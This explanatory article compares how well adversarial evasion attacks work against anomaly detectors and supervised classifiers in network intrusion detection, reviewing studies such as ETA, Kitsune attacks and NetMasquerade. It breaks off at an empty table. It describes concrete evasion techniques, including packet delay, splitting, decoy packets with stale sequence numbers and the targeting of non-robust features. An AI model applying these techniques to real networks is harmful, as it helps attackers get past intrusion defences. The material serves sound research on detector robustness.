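# Why attacks on anomaly detectors often succeed less than attacks on supervised classifiers

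## How anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers reach a decision

An anomaly detector is a model that learns from normal data and flags inputs that differ from that data. Banks use anomaly detection to catch fraudulent payments, factories use it to find faulty parts, and network operators use it to spot intrusions. A supervised classifier can do the same job, but it learns from labelled examples of both normal and harmful inputs and assigns each new input to one of the two classes.

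Attackers alter harmful inputs to get them past both anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers. Several studies, mostly of network intrusion detection, have found that alterations that fool neural-network classifiers almost every time rarely fool anomaly detectors. Other attacks, however, get past anomaly detectors easily. Because an attacker is trying to change the model's decision, an explanation has to start with how each kind of model reaches that decision.

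### Two kinds of training

To build a supervised classifier for network traffic, an expert collects normal traffic and recorded attacks and labels each example. Training then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a network intrusion detector of that name, raises practical objections to this approach: labelling is slow and expensive, attacks change over time, and nobody can collect every class of malicious traffic in advance. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau and colleagues, 2024) adds that attackers often design new attacks to differ from known ones, so a labelled collection goes out of date.

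An anomaly detector needs only normal data. This suits the problem because normal examples tend to resemble one another, while anomalies need not, as *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out. A port scan and a stolen video feed, for example, have little in common beyond being unusual on a given network. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) expresses the idea in terms of probability, saying that normal data concentrate in a fairly small region of the space of possible inputs and anomalies may fall anywhere else.

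The data used to train an anomaly detector is usually only assumed to be normal. Ruff and colleagues note that datasets known to contain only normal examples are rare, and that undetected anomalies in the training set distort what the model learns to treat as normal.

### The score and the threshold

Most anomaly detectors give each input $x$ a number $s(x)$, the anomaly score, with higher values meaning less normal. The decision rule is then very short:

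$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. The inputs that score below $t$ make up the normal region.

Operators usually set $t$ without using harmful examples. They pick a tolerable false-positive rate, run the detector on normal data, and set $t$ to the matching percentile of the scores. With 10,000 normal examples and a target of 1%, $t$ is the 99th percentile, which 100 of the scores exceed. If future normal data resemble this sample, about 1% will set off an alarm. This procedure does not set the detection rate, which depends on the scores of harmful inputs.

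Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be far too high. One of the surveillance cameras in the Kitsune experiments sent about 320 packets a second on average, so a detector that scored every packet at that rate would raise about three false alarms a second for that camera alone. Mirsky and colleagues therefore measured detection at false-positive rates of 0.1% and zero. They also describe two other ways of choosing $t$. An operator can use the largest score seen during training, optionally multiplied by a sensitivity factor of at least one, or can fit a probability distribution to the training scores and flag any score that is very unlikely under it. They call using the maximum alone the naive approach. With that approach, a single odd packet in the training data can raise the threshold for everything that follows.

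Lowering the threshold $t$ shrinks the normal region, so the detector catches more harmful inputs but also raises more false alarms. The smaller region is also harder for an attacker to reach, so an attack's reported success rate depends partly on $t$.

### How common detectors compute the score

The one-class support vector machine maps each input to a point $\phi(x)$ in a space that may have many more dimensions. A function called a kernel supplies the inner products between such points, so the computer never has to work out their coordinates. Training finds a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a flat surface, that separates the mapped normal data from the origin by the widest margin. The score is

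$$s(x) = \rho - \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle$$

where $w$ gives the hyperplane's direction and $\rho$ its offset. The threshold here is zero, and a setting $\nu$, chosen before training, limits the share of training points that may fall on the wrong side. A closely related method, support vector data description (SVDD), finds the smallest sphere that encloses the training data. Dahia and Pamplona Segundo (2020), in *Meta Learning for Few-Shot One-class Classification*, note that the two methods are equivalent under the commonly used Gaussian kernel, so it does little harm to picture both as drawing a tight envelope around the normal data. Researchers call detectors of this sort one-class classifiers.

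Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced, replaces the fixed mapping with a neural network $\phi_\omega$ whose weights $\omega$ come from training. The score is the squared distance between the network's output and a centre $c$:

$$s(x) = \lVert \phi_\omega(x) - c \rVert^2$$

In its simplest form, training minimises the average of this quantity over the normal data. A network that sent every input to $c$ would meet this objective perfectly but detect nothing, and the training set has no harmful examples to penalise it. Dahia and Pamplona Segundo describe the original safeguard, which removes the constant "bias" terms from the layers so that the network cannot easily produce the same output for every input.

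An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input. An encoder $e$ compresses the input into a shorter code, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the input from the code. Because the code is too short to hold everything, the network has to rely on regularities in the training data. The score is the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2$$

Designers of reconstruction-based detectors expect them to reconstruct normal inputs almost exactly and anomalies poorly. Suppose that normal inputs have two features that are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, and that a linear autoencoder with a one-number code has learned to reconstruct them. It reconstructs (1, 1) exactly, which gives a score of 0, and reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 0.5. But it also reconstructs (100, 100) exactly, which gives a score of 0, although nothing like that input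 appeared in training. The review by Ruff and colleagues lists good reconstruction of anomalies among the known faults of these detectors.

The isolation forest works quite differently. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed to isolate anomalies directly instead of first building a profile of normal data. Each tree in the forest starts from a small random sample. As *RIFT* (2026) sets out the procedure, the algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature, divides the sample in two, and repeats the process on each part until every point stands alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. An unusual point tends to end up alone after few splits. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits on the path to $x$ across all trees, the score, which *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022)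 gives in full, is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\big(\ln(n-1) + 0.5772\big) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each sample and $c(n)$ is a typical path length that puts forests of different sizes on one scale. For $n = 256$, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A point that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and a point that takes only four scores about 0.76. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, and scores well below 0.5 indicate an ordinary point.

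KitNET, the detector inside Kitsune, combines many small autoencoders. For every packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two parties. These statistics cover packet sizes, packet counts and the delays between packets over five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute. A clustering step groups statistics that rise and fall together, up to a maximum group size. Each group has its own three-layer autoencoder, which reconstructs the group's values and outputs a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed values.

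These errors then become the input to one further autoencoder. If $z$ is the list of $k$ errors from the first layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the training data, and $\hat z$ is the last autoencoder's copy of that list, the score for the packet is

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_i - \hat z_i)^2}$$

KitNET scores a packet by how unusual the pattern of its first-layer errors is, rather than simply adding the errors up. If the errors for two groups of features normally rise together, a packet that raises only one of them can score higher than the sizes of the two errors would suggest. KitNET learns from each training packet once and then discards it. In the published experiments, it trained on the first million packets of each recording.

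### Where the boundary lies

Every anomaly detector described above has a decision boundary that an attacker can cross, just as a classifier does, so the lack of a boundary can't explain why anomaly detectors resist attacks. The boundary is the set of inputs for which $s(x) = t$, and the detector raises an alarm on only one side of it. (An isolation forest's score changes in jumps, so its boundary is where the score jumps past $t$.)

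A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of normal and harmful inputs, and training puts its boundary wherever it best divides the two classes. It typically outputs an estimated probability that an input is harmful, and flags the input when that probability exceeds one half. Suppose the inputs have a single feature, with normal examples near 0 and attacks near 10. A simple classifier might place its boundary at 5 and accept everything below, including −100, a value that resembles neither class. An anomaly detector trained on the normal examples alone might accept only values from −3 to 3, because its boundary follows the normal data.

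The difference therefore comes more from the training data than from the type of model. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with a hybrid. They label real normal data as one class, scatter artificial points across the input space as the other, and train an ordinary neural-network classifier to tell the two apart. The artificial points only provide a contrast to the normal data and are not meant to look like attacks. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the region the classifier accepts converges on the true normal region as the amount of data grows. Because its training includes no real attacks, the classifier learns what is normal, as an anomaly detector does.

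### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a harmful input so that a trained model does not flag it. For example, someone scanning a network for weak machines might space out the probes so that the traffic statistics look ordinary. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, but a real one for Kitsune, which treats all traffic during its training period as harmless.

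The attack success rate is the share of altered harmful inputs that escape detection. Studies differ on whether to include inputs that the model missed before they were altered, so their success rates may not be comparable.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters and can compute exactly how any change to the input would affect the output. When the model is hidden, the two main options are transfer attacks and query attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model, alters inputs until they fool the surrogate, and sends them to the target in the hope that they fool it too. In a query attack, the attacker submits trial inputs to the target and uses its outputs to guide the next attempt. Those outputs may be full scores or only "flagged" and "not flagged".

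An adaptive attack is designed for the particular detector in use. Even when a study gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector, the attack may still be weak, because the study can run a standard attack written for classifiers.

The stock attack is usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or its repeated form, projected gradient descent (PGD). Both use the gradient, which shows for each feature whether a small increase would raise or lower some quantity. Here the quantity is the loss $J$, a measure of how far the classifier's output $f(x)$ is from the correct label $y$. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, give formulas for both methods, and a single expression covers them:

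$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_k), y))\big)$$

The attacker moves every feature by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any feature that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. FGSM starts from the original input and takes one step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. PGD starts from a random point within the permitted range and takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time, which generally makes it the stronger attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate.

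The same method works against an anomaly detector if the attacker replaces $J$ with $-s(x_k)$, so that each step lowers the anomaly score, and stops once the score falls below $t$. This requires a score with a usable gradient. Deep SVDD and autoencoders have one, though the gradient of a reconstruction error has complications. An isolation forest does not, because its score is constant between jumps, so an attacker has to query the detector or use a surrogate model instead.

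An attack aimed at a classifier does not use $s(x)$, and whether its output also looks normal may depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues give an example from image recognition with MagNet, a detector that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to catch altered images before they reach a classifier. MagNet caught every FGSM image made with $\varepsilon = 32$, but only 3% of those made with $\varepsilon = 16$.

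## Direct comparisons of attack success

Measuring the gap in attack success between anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers requires running the same attacks on both, which few studies do. Intrusion-detection researchers use the term "anomaly-based" for both kinds of model, so some studies that appear to compare them tested only supervised classifiers.

### Two meanings of "anomaly-based"

Network security researchers contrast anomaly-based detectors with signature-based ones, which compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. They often call any detector that uses machine learning instead of such a list "anomaly-based", even one that learned from labelled attacks.

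Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021), in *Detect & Reject for Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use the term "anomaly-based" in this loose way. They study transfer between intrusion detectors they call anomaly-based, but all of the detectors learned from labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks. They split the training records of NSL-KDD, a widely used collection of labelled network connections, into two halves. They trained a deep neural network on one half, which held 26,938 normal records and 23,453 attacks. They trained a support vector machine, a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a linear discriminant analysis on the other half, which had almost the same mix. The support vector machine was the ordinary two-class kind, not the one-class version.

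Debicha and colleagues then altered test records with FGSM and PGD to fool the neural network, and gave the altered records to the other five models. All five lost accuracy, though less than the network did. The decision tree and the random forest lost the least, and the researchers suggest this may be because trees have no gradient. Despite the label, none of the six models was an anomaly detector, so the experiment does not show that attacks transfer easily to anomaly detectors. The composition of a model's training set is a better guide than its name to whether it is an anomaly detector.

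### Ten detectors and six attacks

In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked eight supervised classifiers and two anomaly detectors. This is the broadest comparison that includes both kinds of model.

Four of the classifiers were fully connected neural networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and three published designs, AlertNet, IDSNet and DeepNet. Two were ensembles of decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. The remaining two analyze the sequence of packet lengths or arrival times, MaMPF with a Markov model and FS-Net with a recurrent neural network. The anomaly detectors were KitNET, the ensemble of autoencoders inside Kitsune, and DiFF-RF, which divides the data with random binary trees, much as an isolation forest does.

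Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on two sets of features. Flow features, such as duration and number of packets, describe a whole connection. They came from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset recorded on a large test network. Packet features were the running traffic statistics that Kitsune computes for each packet, and came from the Kitsune recordings. The detailed results cover botnet traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and traffic from Mirai, a botnet that infects connected devices, from the Kitsune recordings. The Mirai test set held 10,946 normal and 9,638 malicious packets.

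All six attacks were transfer attacks, but they used different surrogates:

- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, looks for the features with the most influence on a model's output and changes those. The surrogate was an MLP.
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change that produces the wrong answer. The surrogate was a deep-learning model.
- ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates gradients by comparing a model's outputs on slightly different inputs. The surrogate was an ensemble of several models.
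- HSJA, the HopSkipJump attack, needs only a model's decisions. It also used an ensemble.
- The GAN attack uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other, to produce changes that follow the statistics expected of the protocol. Its designers wrote it to fool deep neural networks.
- ETA, the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed, uses an ensemble of neural networks and trees.

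On the packet features, these attacks had the following success rates, in per cent:

| Detector | Type | JSMA | C&W | ZOO | HSJA | GAN | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | neural classifier | 89.97 | 98.72 | 67.79 | 51 | 47.34 | 84.62 |
| AlertNet | neural classifier | 88 | 97.23 | 56.32 | 52 | 56.23 | 83.34 |
| IDSNet | neural classifier | 86.23 | 96.24 | 65.20 | 56.12 | 54.34 | 82.65 |
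| DeepNet | neural classifier | 83.35 | 88.34 | 18.27 | 45.56 | 57.34 | 85.56 |
| FS-Net | sequence classifier | 72 | 85.34 | 55.60 | 43 | 65.43 | 83.20 |
| MaMPF | sequence classifier | 73 | 87.34 | 56.30 | 46 | 67.34 | 82.10 |
| Random forest | tree classifier | 0.00 | 12.10 | 14 | 12 | 26.32 | 62.76 |
| XGBoost | tree classifier | 7.35 | 18.12 | 10.27 | 10 | 28.56 | 59.40 |
| KitNET | anomaly detector | 1.21 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 32.22 | 34.56 | 69.66 |
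| DiFF-RF | anomaly detector | 4.56 | 45.01 | 25.23 | 42.39 | 46.32 | 56.84 |

JSMA succeeded 89.97% of the time against the MLP but only 1.21% of the time against KitNET. Results like this give anomaly detectors their reputation for resisting attacks. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because JSMA's surrogate was also an MLP and so closely resembled the MLP target. But JSMA also succeeded at least 83% of the time against the other three fully connected networks, so the gap between neural classifiers and KitNET is real in this experiment.

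The results for the tree classifiers make it hard to attribute that gap to anomaly detection. JSMA never fooled the random forest and fooled XGBoost 7.35% of the time, although both were trained on labelled attacks. On average, the two tree classifiers were harder to fool than the two anomaly detectors in five of the six attacks. With HSJA, for instance, the average success rate was 11% against the tree classifiers and 37% against the anomaly detectors. The exception was JSMA, where the averages differed by less than one percentage point. Much of the gap therefore seems to be between neural classifiers that resemble the surrogate and models that do not.

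Similar architecture can't fully explain why attacks carry over, though. C&W succeeded 2.56% of the time against KitNET and 45.01% against DiFF-RF, even though KitNET consists of neural networks, like the surrogate used to build the attack, and DiFF-RF consists of trees. What a model learned to do may also matter.

The results on flow features are another reason for caution. On these features, JSMA succeeded 98% of the time against the MLP and 8.33% against KitNET, but only 4.79% against DeepNet, a supervised neural classifier. JSMA had fooled DeepNet on 83.35% of attempts with packet features. Changing the data and features can therefore greatly change how often the same attack succeeds against the same design.

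Two details of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the exact figures. KitNET detected 94% of the malicious packets before any alteration, so it already missed about 6%, which is more than JSMA's 1.21% success rate. The percentages clearly depend on how the experiment treats inputs that the detector already misses. Zhang and colleagues also altered the computed features, not the packets themselves, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to work back from Kitsune's features to real traffic.

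### How ETA works

Zhang and colleagues designed ETA to fool many kinds of model at once. It combines a surrogate model, a way of choosing which features to change, a way of estimating gradients, and limits on the changes.

The surrogate is a weighted ensemble of $n$ models, $f_1$ to $f_n$, some of them neural networks and some trees. Each model outputs a number that rises with its confidence that the input is malicious. For an input $x$ and a change $\delta$, the attack solves

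$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, g_i(x,\delta) - \gamma\,\Big\lVert w - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\rVert_2^2, \qquad g_i(x,\delta) = f_i(x+\delta) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The term $g_i$ is small when model $i$ classifies the altered input as harmless and the change is small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The attack alternates between adjusting $\delta$ to reduce the sum and adjusting the weights $w$ to increase it. Suppose an input gets 0.9 from a random forest and 0.1 from a neural network. The weights shift towards the random forest, so the next change to the input mainly targets it. The term with $\gamma$ keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. This is meant to stop the attack from settling on a change that fools only the easiest models.

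Next, ETA decides which features to alter. It first estimates each feature's importance with a Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint reward among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are the $d$ features, and the reward $v(S)$ is the amount by which knowing the features in a set $S$ reduces the model's average error:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

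where $F$ is the set of all features. With two features, the formula simply averages a feature's contribution when it comes first and when it comes second. If feature A alone reduces the error by 0.4, feature B alone by 0.2 and both together by 0.5, then A's value is the average of 0.4 and 0.3, or 0.35, and B's is 0.15.

ETA then measures how sensitive the model is to each feature by attacking that feature alone or in a small group. For flow features, it uses the success rate of those attacks. For packet features, it uses the resulting drop in the model's performance, because changing one or a few of these features rarely makes an attack succeed. Zhang and colleagues call a feature that is both important and sensitive "non-robust", and ETA alters only the top non-robust features.

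In their botnet example, malicious flows all had similar values for the total time between forward packets, while normal flows had values across the whole range. A small change to this feature could therefore move a malicious flow into a range where all the training data were normal, which makes the feature non-robust. Flows with the urgent-data flag set were usually malicious, but flows without it could easily be either, so clearing the flag would not make a malicious flow look normal. In the botnet data, attacks on flow duration alone had a sensitivity of 1.0, the maximum, compared with about 0.35 for the urgent-data flag.

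Since trees have no gradient, ETA estimates one from the outputs of the ensemble:

$$\nabla g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} u_j\,\big(g(x+\sigma u_j)-g(x)\big)$$

The attacker tries $q$ small random steps $\sigma u_j$, changing only the chosen features, and measures how each affects the objective $g$. Steps that change $g$ more get more weight in estimating which direction should lower it. The attacker then moves the input in that direction and repeats the process until the altered input fools the surrogate or the attack reaches its iteration limit.

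After every step, ETA restores features that might break the protocol or disable the attack if changed. It keeps the remaining features within the range found in real attacks of the same type, and recalculates any feature that depends on others, such as average packet size.

### How much ETA narrows the gap

On the packet features, ETA had a success rate of 69.66% against KitNET, about twice that of the best rival attack. Against the random forest, it reached 62.76%, while no rival attack exceeded 26.32%. ETA was less effective than C&W against the four fully connected networks, averaging 84% to C&W's 95%, but its results varied much less from one detector to another. It averaged 61% against the two tree classifiers and 63% against the two anomaly detectors.

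Zhang and colleagues list ETA's failure to reach a high success rate against anomaly detectors as a limitation. With packet features, ETA also fell short against tree classifiers. Its success rate was almost the same against both groups, and roughly 20 points higher against neural classifiers. With flow features, however, ETA fooled both tree classifiers more than 97% of the time, compared with 68.10% for the anomaly detector KitNET and 78.57% for the anomaly detector DiFF-RF.

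They also tested parts of ETA separately, including the attack with different surrogate models. With an MLP surrogate, the attack fooled neural networks such as AlertNet about half the time on average, but fooled XGBoost only 0.64% and 3.40% of the time on two CIC-IDS2017 datasets. Random forest and XGBoost worked well as surrogates for each other but poorly for other models. With the weighted ensemble as the surrogate, success rates ranged from 35% to 100%. An attacker with a tree surrogate would therefore have fooled supervised trees fairly easily, and the success rates against trees under JSMA and C&W were low in good part because the surrogate was a neural network.

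Feature selection mattered most for the anomaly detectors. With an MLP as the surrogate, restricting the changes to non-robust features made little difference against models such as AlertNet but made attacks on KitNET and DiFF-RF considerably more successful. With an ensemble surrogate, the same restriction raised transfer by an average of 30%. Changing fewer features is probably not the only reason for the improvement, since JSMA also tries to change few features and did badly against both anomaly detectors.

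The ETA attack was tested on five supervised models. It succeeded at least 90% of the time with only 1% of the target's training set, and every time with 8%. However, these tests used a surrogate of the same type as the target and included no anomaly detector. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between models that shared more non-robust features, but that test included no anomaly detector either.

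None of the individual surrogates they name is an anomaly detector either, so a transfer attack might do better than ETA's 69.66% against KitNET. The choice of surrogate matters even among autoencoders. *Toward Transferable Adversarial Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) reports that attacks on autoencoder-based detectors transfer significantly better from an autoencoder without nonlinear activation functions than from an ordinary one.

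### Attacks tailored to each model

An attacker who can query the target does not need a surrogate. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) used this kind of attack to compare an isolation forest with three supervised tree ensembles (a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM). It used two datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. IoT-23 contains malware recorded on real devices, and Bot-IoT contains botnet activity from a test network that included simulated devices.

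Their attack method, A2PM, learns which values and combinations of values occur in each type of attack and makes changes that stay within those patterns. It altered each malicious flow repeatedly until the model classified the flow as normal or 30 attempts had failed. The method used the target model's predictions, so it made different examples for each detector. Vitorino and colleagues calculated accuracy on the malicious flows alone, so in their tests of normal against malicious traffic, accuracy equals the detection rate.

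On IoT-23, all four models detected more than 99% of the original malicious flows. After the attack, XGBoost had the lowest detection rate, 68.35%, so the isolation forest did better than at least one supervised model. On Bot-IoT, the isolation forest began below 85% and fell to 34.31%. Only LightGBM did worse, at 26.04%. The random forest, a supervised model, was the least affected of the four in these tests.

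This is weak evidence that anomaly detectors have no special resistance once the attacker can query them, because the isolation forest was hardly an anomaly detector in the usual sense. Attacks made up 40% of its training data for IoT-23 and 50% for Bot-IoT. When attacks make up half the data, they form dense groups of their own and may take as many splits to isolate as normal flows do.

Bot-IoT also had very little normal data, only 477 of its 668,522 flows. About 334 of these (70%) went into the training set. Vitorino and colleagues must have discarded nearly all the attack flows to bring attacks down to half of the isolation forest's training data, which would leave about 670 flows in total. This training set may have contributed as much as the attack to the drop to 34.31%.

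Vitorino and colleagues repeated the test after adding one altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data. The isolation forest then kept a detection rate of 99.98% on IoT-23 throughout the attack. On Bot-IoT, the three supervised models consistently scored above 97%, but the isolation forest did not. Training on altered attacks is a natural defence for a supervised classifier, but it isn't available to an anomaly detector that learns only from normal data.

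Tree classifiers do not always resist attacks either. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 27% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, while a convolutional neural network kept an accuracy of 96% under the same attack. The study compared only supervised classifiers, but its ranking of trees and neural networks is the opposite of the one Zhang and colleagues found with packet features.

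### Comparisons using altered packets

Two recent studies changed the traffic itself and not just the features. In *Evaluating Traffic Reshaping Attacks Against Machine-Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, Bushur (2026) altered the timing of malicious packets and tested them against Kitsune and three supervised classifiers (a random forest, LightGBM, and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data). All four models used Kitsune's features. One version of the attack sent packets at a fixed interval, and the other used intervals from a neural network trained on the timing of normal traffic.

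The table gives detection rates, in per cent, before and after the fixed-interval attack, for classifiers that had trained only on unaltered attacks:

| Malicious traffic | Kitsune | Random forest | LightGBM | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDP flood | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Mirai | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Fuzzing | 100 → 51.7 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.8 |
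| Active wiretap | 72.2 → 51.1 | 100 → 100 | 68.2 → 0 | 100 → 100 |

An SSDP flood overwhelms a target with replies from networked devices, fuzzing sends a system unexpected inputs to find weaknesses, and an active wiretap intercepts traffic on the network. In every case, the learned timing produced detection rates within five percentage points of the rates for these attacks.

In this comparison, the anomaly detector Kitsune was generally easier to evade than the three supervised classifiers, the reverse of the usual pattern. Kitsune missed every retimed packet in the SSDP flood, while all three classifiers caught every one. In the fuzzing traffic, Kitsune missed nearly half the packets and the classifiers missed almost none. The only classifier that did worse than Kitsune was LightGBM on the wiretap traffic. All four models failed on the Mirai traffic.

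But the test favoured the classifiers. Bushur isolated a single malicious flow for each type of attack and kept the last 20% of its packets for testing, so the classifiers had trained on earlier packets from the same flow. The classifiers also relied heavily on statistics about the sender and the pair of communicating hosts, and may have recognised traits of the flow that a change in timing did not affect. Kitsune had no examples of the attack to learn from. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform against an unfamiliar attack.

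Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, tested five attacks on six detectors with 12 types of malicious traffic. Their own attack, NetMasquerade, retimes packets and inserts dummy ones so that a malicious flow resembles normal traffic. It learns which changes work by sending trial traffic and observing whether the target blocks it. The detectors included Kitsune and Whisper, which Liu and colleagues class as unsupervised anomaly detectors, and NetBeacon, which they class as supervised. Average success rates against these three, in per cent, were:

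| Attack | Kitsune | Whisper | NetBeacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes in timing | 11.7 | 10.9 | 19.4 |
| Random timing plus extra packets | 41.6 | 52.2 | 39.2 |
| Traffic Manipulator | 80.2 | 58.3 | 48.5 |
| Amoeba | 65.0 | 96.3 | 84.9 |
| NetMasquerade | 91.8 | 98.8 | 98.1 |

Traffic Manipulator and Amoeba are earlier attacks by other researchers. Traffic Manipulator had an advantage against Kitsune because it used Kitsune's own feature extractor. Amoeba's success rate against Kitsune counts two types of traffic as failures because Amoeba produced packets of illegal size for them. Excluding those types raises its average success rate to 78% against Kitsune and about 93% against NetBeacon.

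Attack success does not differ consistently between the supervised detector and the two anomaly detectors. Across all six detectors, NetMasquerade had its highest average success rate against Whisper and its lowest against Kitsune. The paper's text gives 99.1% for Kitsune, which would remove that difference, but the 12 individual results average 91.8%.

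## How the threshold and the starting detection rate change the success rate

Some anomaly detectors miss most attacks even before an attacker modifies them to avoid detection. Such a detector can look very resistant to evasion or almost useless, depending on how a study counts successful evasions. Part of the reported gap in attack success rates between anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers may therefore come from the counting method.

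### Three ways to count

Let $D_0$ be the detection rate on the original harmful inputs and $D_1$ the detection rate after the attacker has altered them. Published studies use at least three measures of success:

- The fall in detection, $D_0 - D_1$, in percentage points. *TAD* (2022), a study of defences for intrusion detectors, describes an attack's success rate as the difference in the model's performance before and after the attack.
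- The share of previously detected inputs that now escape. *PhantomCall* (2026), which presents an attack on malware detectors, uses this measure and describes it as the most common one in that field. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) likewise discards files that the classifier got wrong before modification, and *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts only samples that the model first classified correctly.
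- The share of all harmful inputs that escape, $1 - D_1$. *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* (2019) reports this figure. *NetGuise* (2026), on disguising traffic from a censor's classifier, also counts every altered flow, whatever the classifier made of the original, but normally treats a flow that breaks the protocol as a failure.

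Suppose an anomaly detector catches 40 of 100 attacks and a classifier catches all 100. Altering the attacks then gets half of the detected ones past each model. Detection falls by 20 percentage points for the anomaly detector and 50 for the classifier, so the anomaly detector looks more resistant. The escape rate among previously detected attacks is 50% for both. Among all attacks, it is 80% for the anomaly detector and 50% for the classifier, so the classifier looks more resistant by that measure.

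### An attack with full knowledge of three detectors

In *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019) attacked three anomaly detectors using the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. They trained the detectors on Monday's traffic, which contained only normal activity (11.7 million packets, or 529,481 flows), and tested them on traffic from Tuesday to Friday, which included 11 types of attack.

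The first detector was Kitsune with a Gaussian mixture in place of its autoencoders. A Gaussian mixture describes normal data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives a high score to any point improbable under all of them. The second, DAGMM, compresses each flow with an autoencoder and scores the result with a Gaussian mixture, training both parts together. The third used a BiGAN, which is a generative adversarial network with an added encoder. It scored each flow by combining the flow's reconstruction error with the discriminator's output.

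In this white-box attack, the attacker could test each change on an exact copy of the detector before sending anything. The attacker worked from outside the victim's network and could not use more machines or addresses than the original attack.

Kitsune scores individual packets, so against Kitsune the attacker changed the traffic in three ways:

- Delay. If one of the attacker's packets scored above 90% of the threshold, the method searched for a waiting time of up to 15 seconds that would bring the score below that level.
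- Split. If the packet still scored above the threshold, the method divided its contents at a random point and tested the first piece. If that piece passed, the method did the same with the remainder. If it failed, the method restored the copy of Kitsune to its earlier state and tried another point.
- Inject. The attacker cannot alter the victim's replies, which also count as malicious traffic. When a reply scored too high, the method looked for a fake packet to send just before it, such that both would score below the threshold. The fake packet might carry an outdated sequence number or expire just before reaching the victim, so that Kitsune would process it but the victim would not.

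If no change helped, the original packet went out as it was.

DAGMM and the BiGAN detector score whole flows, so Hashemi and colleagues attacked their features with gradients. They left features of the victim's packets alone and, as in ETA, recalculated any feature that followed from others. A mask $m$, a list of ones and zeros, marked the features that the attack could change directly. The attack then used gradient descent to reduce

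$$s(x + \delta \odot m)$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. The first mask allowed changes only to features that an attacker can set independently, such as the number of packets sent. If that failed, two wider masks added features that depend on the whole packet sequence, such as the standard deviation of packet sizes. Because real packets might not reproduce those values exactly, the attack continued until the score was some way below the threshold. Some of the altered flows may not correspond to any possible traffic, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the DAGMM and BiGAN results as a lower bound on robustness.

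### The same results under each measure

Hashemi and colleagues set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10%. They reported detection rates averaged over the types of attack, and the last three columns are calculated from those averages. All figures are percentages, except the fall, which is in percentage points.

| Detector | Detected before | Detected after | Fall in detection | Detected inputs that escape | All inputs that escape |
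|---|---|---|---|---|---|
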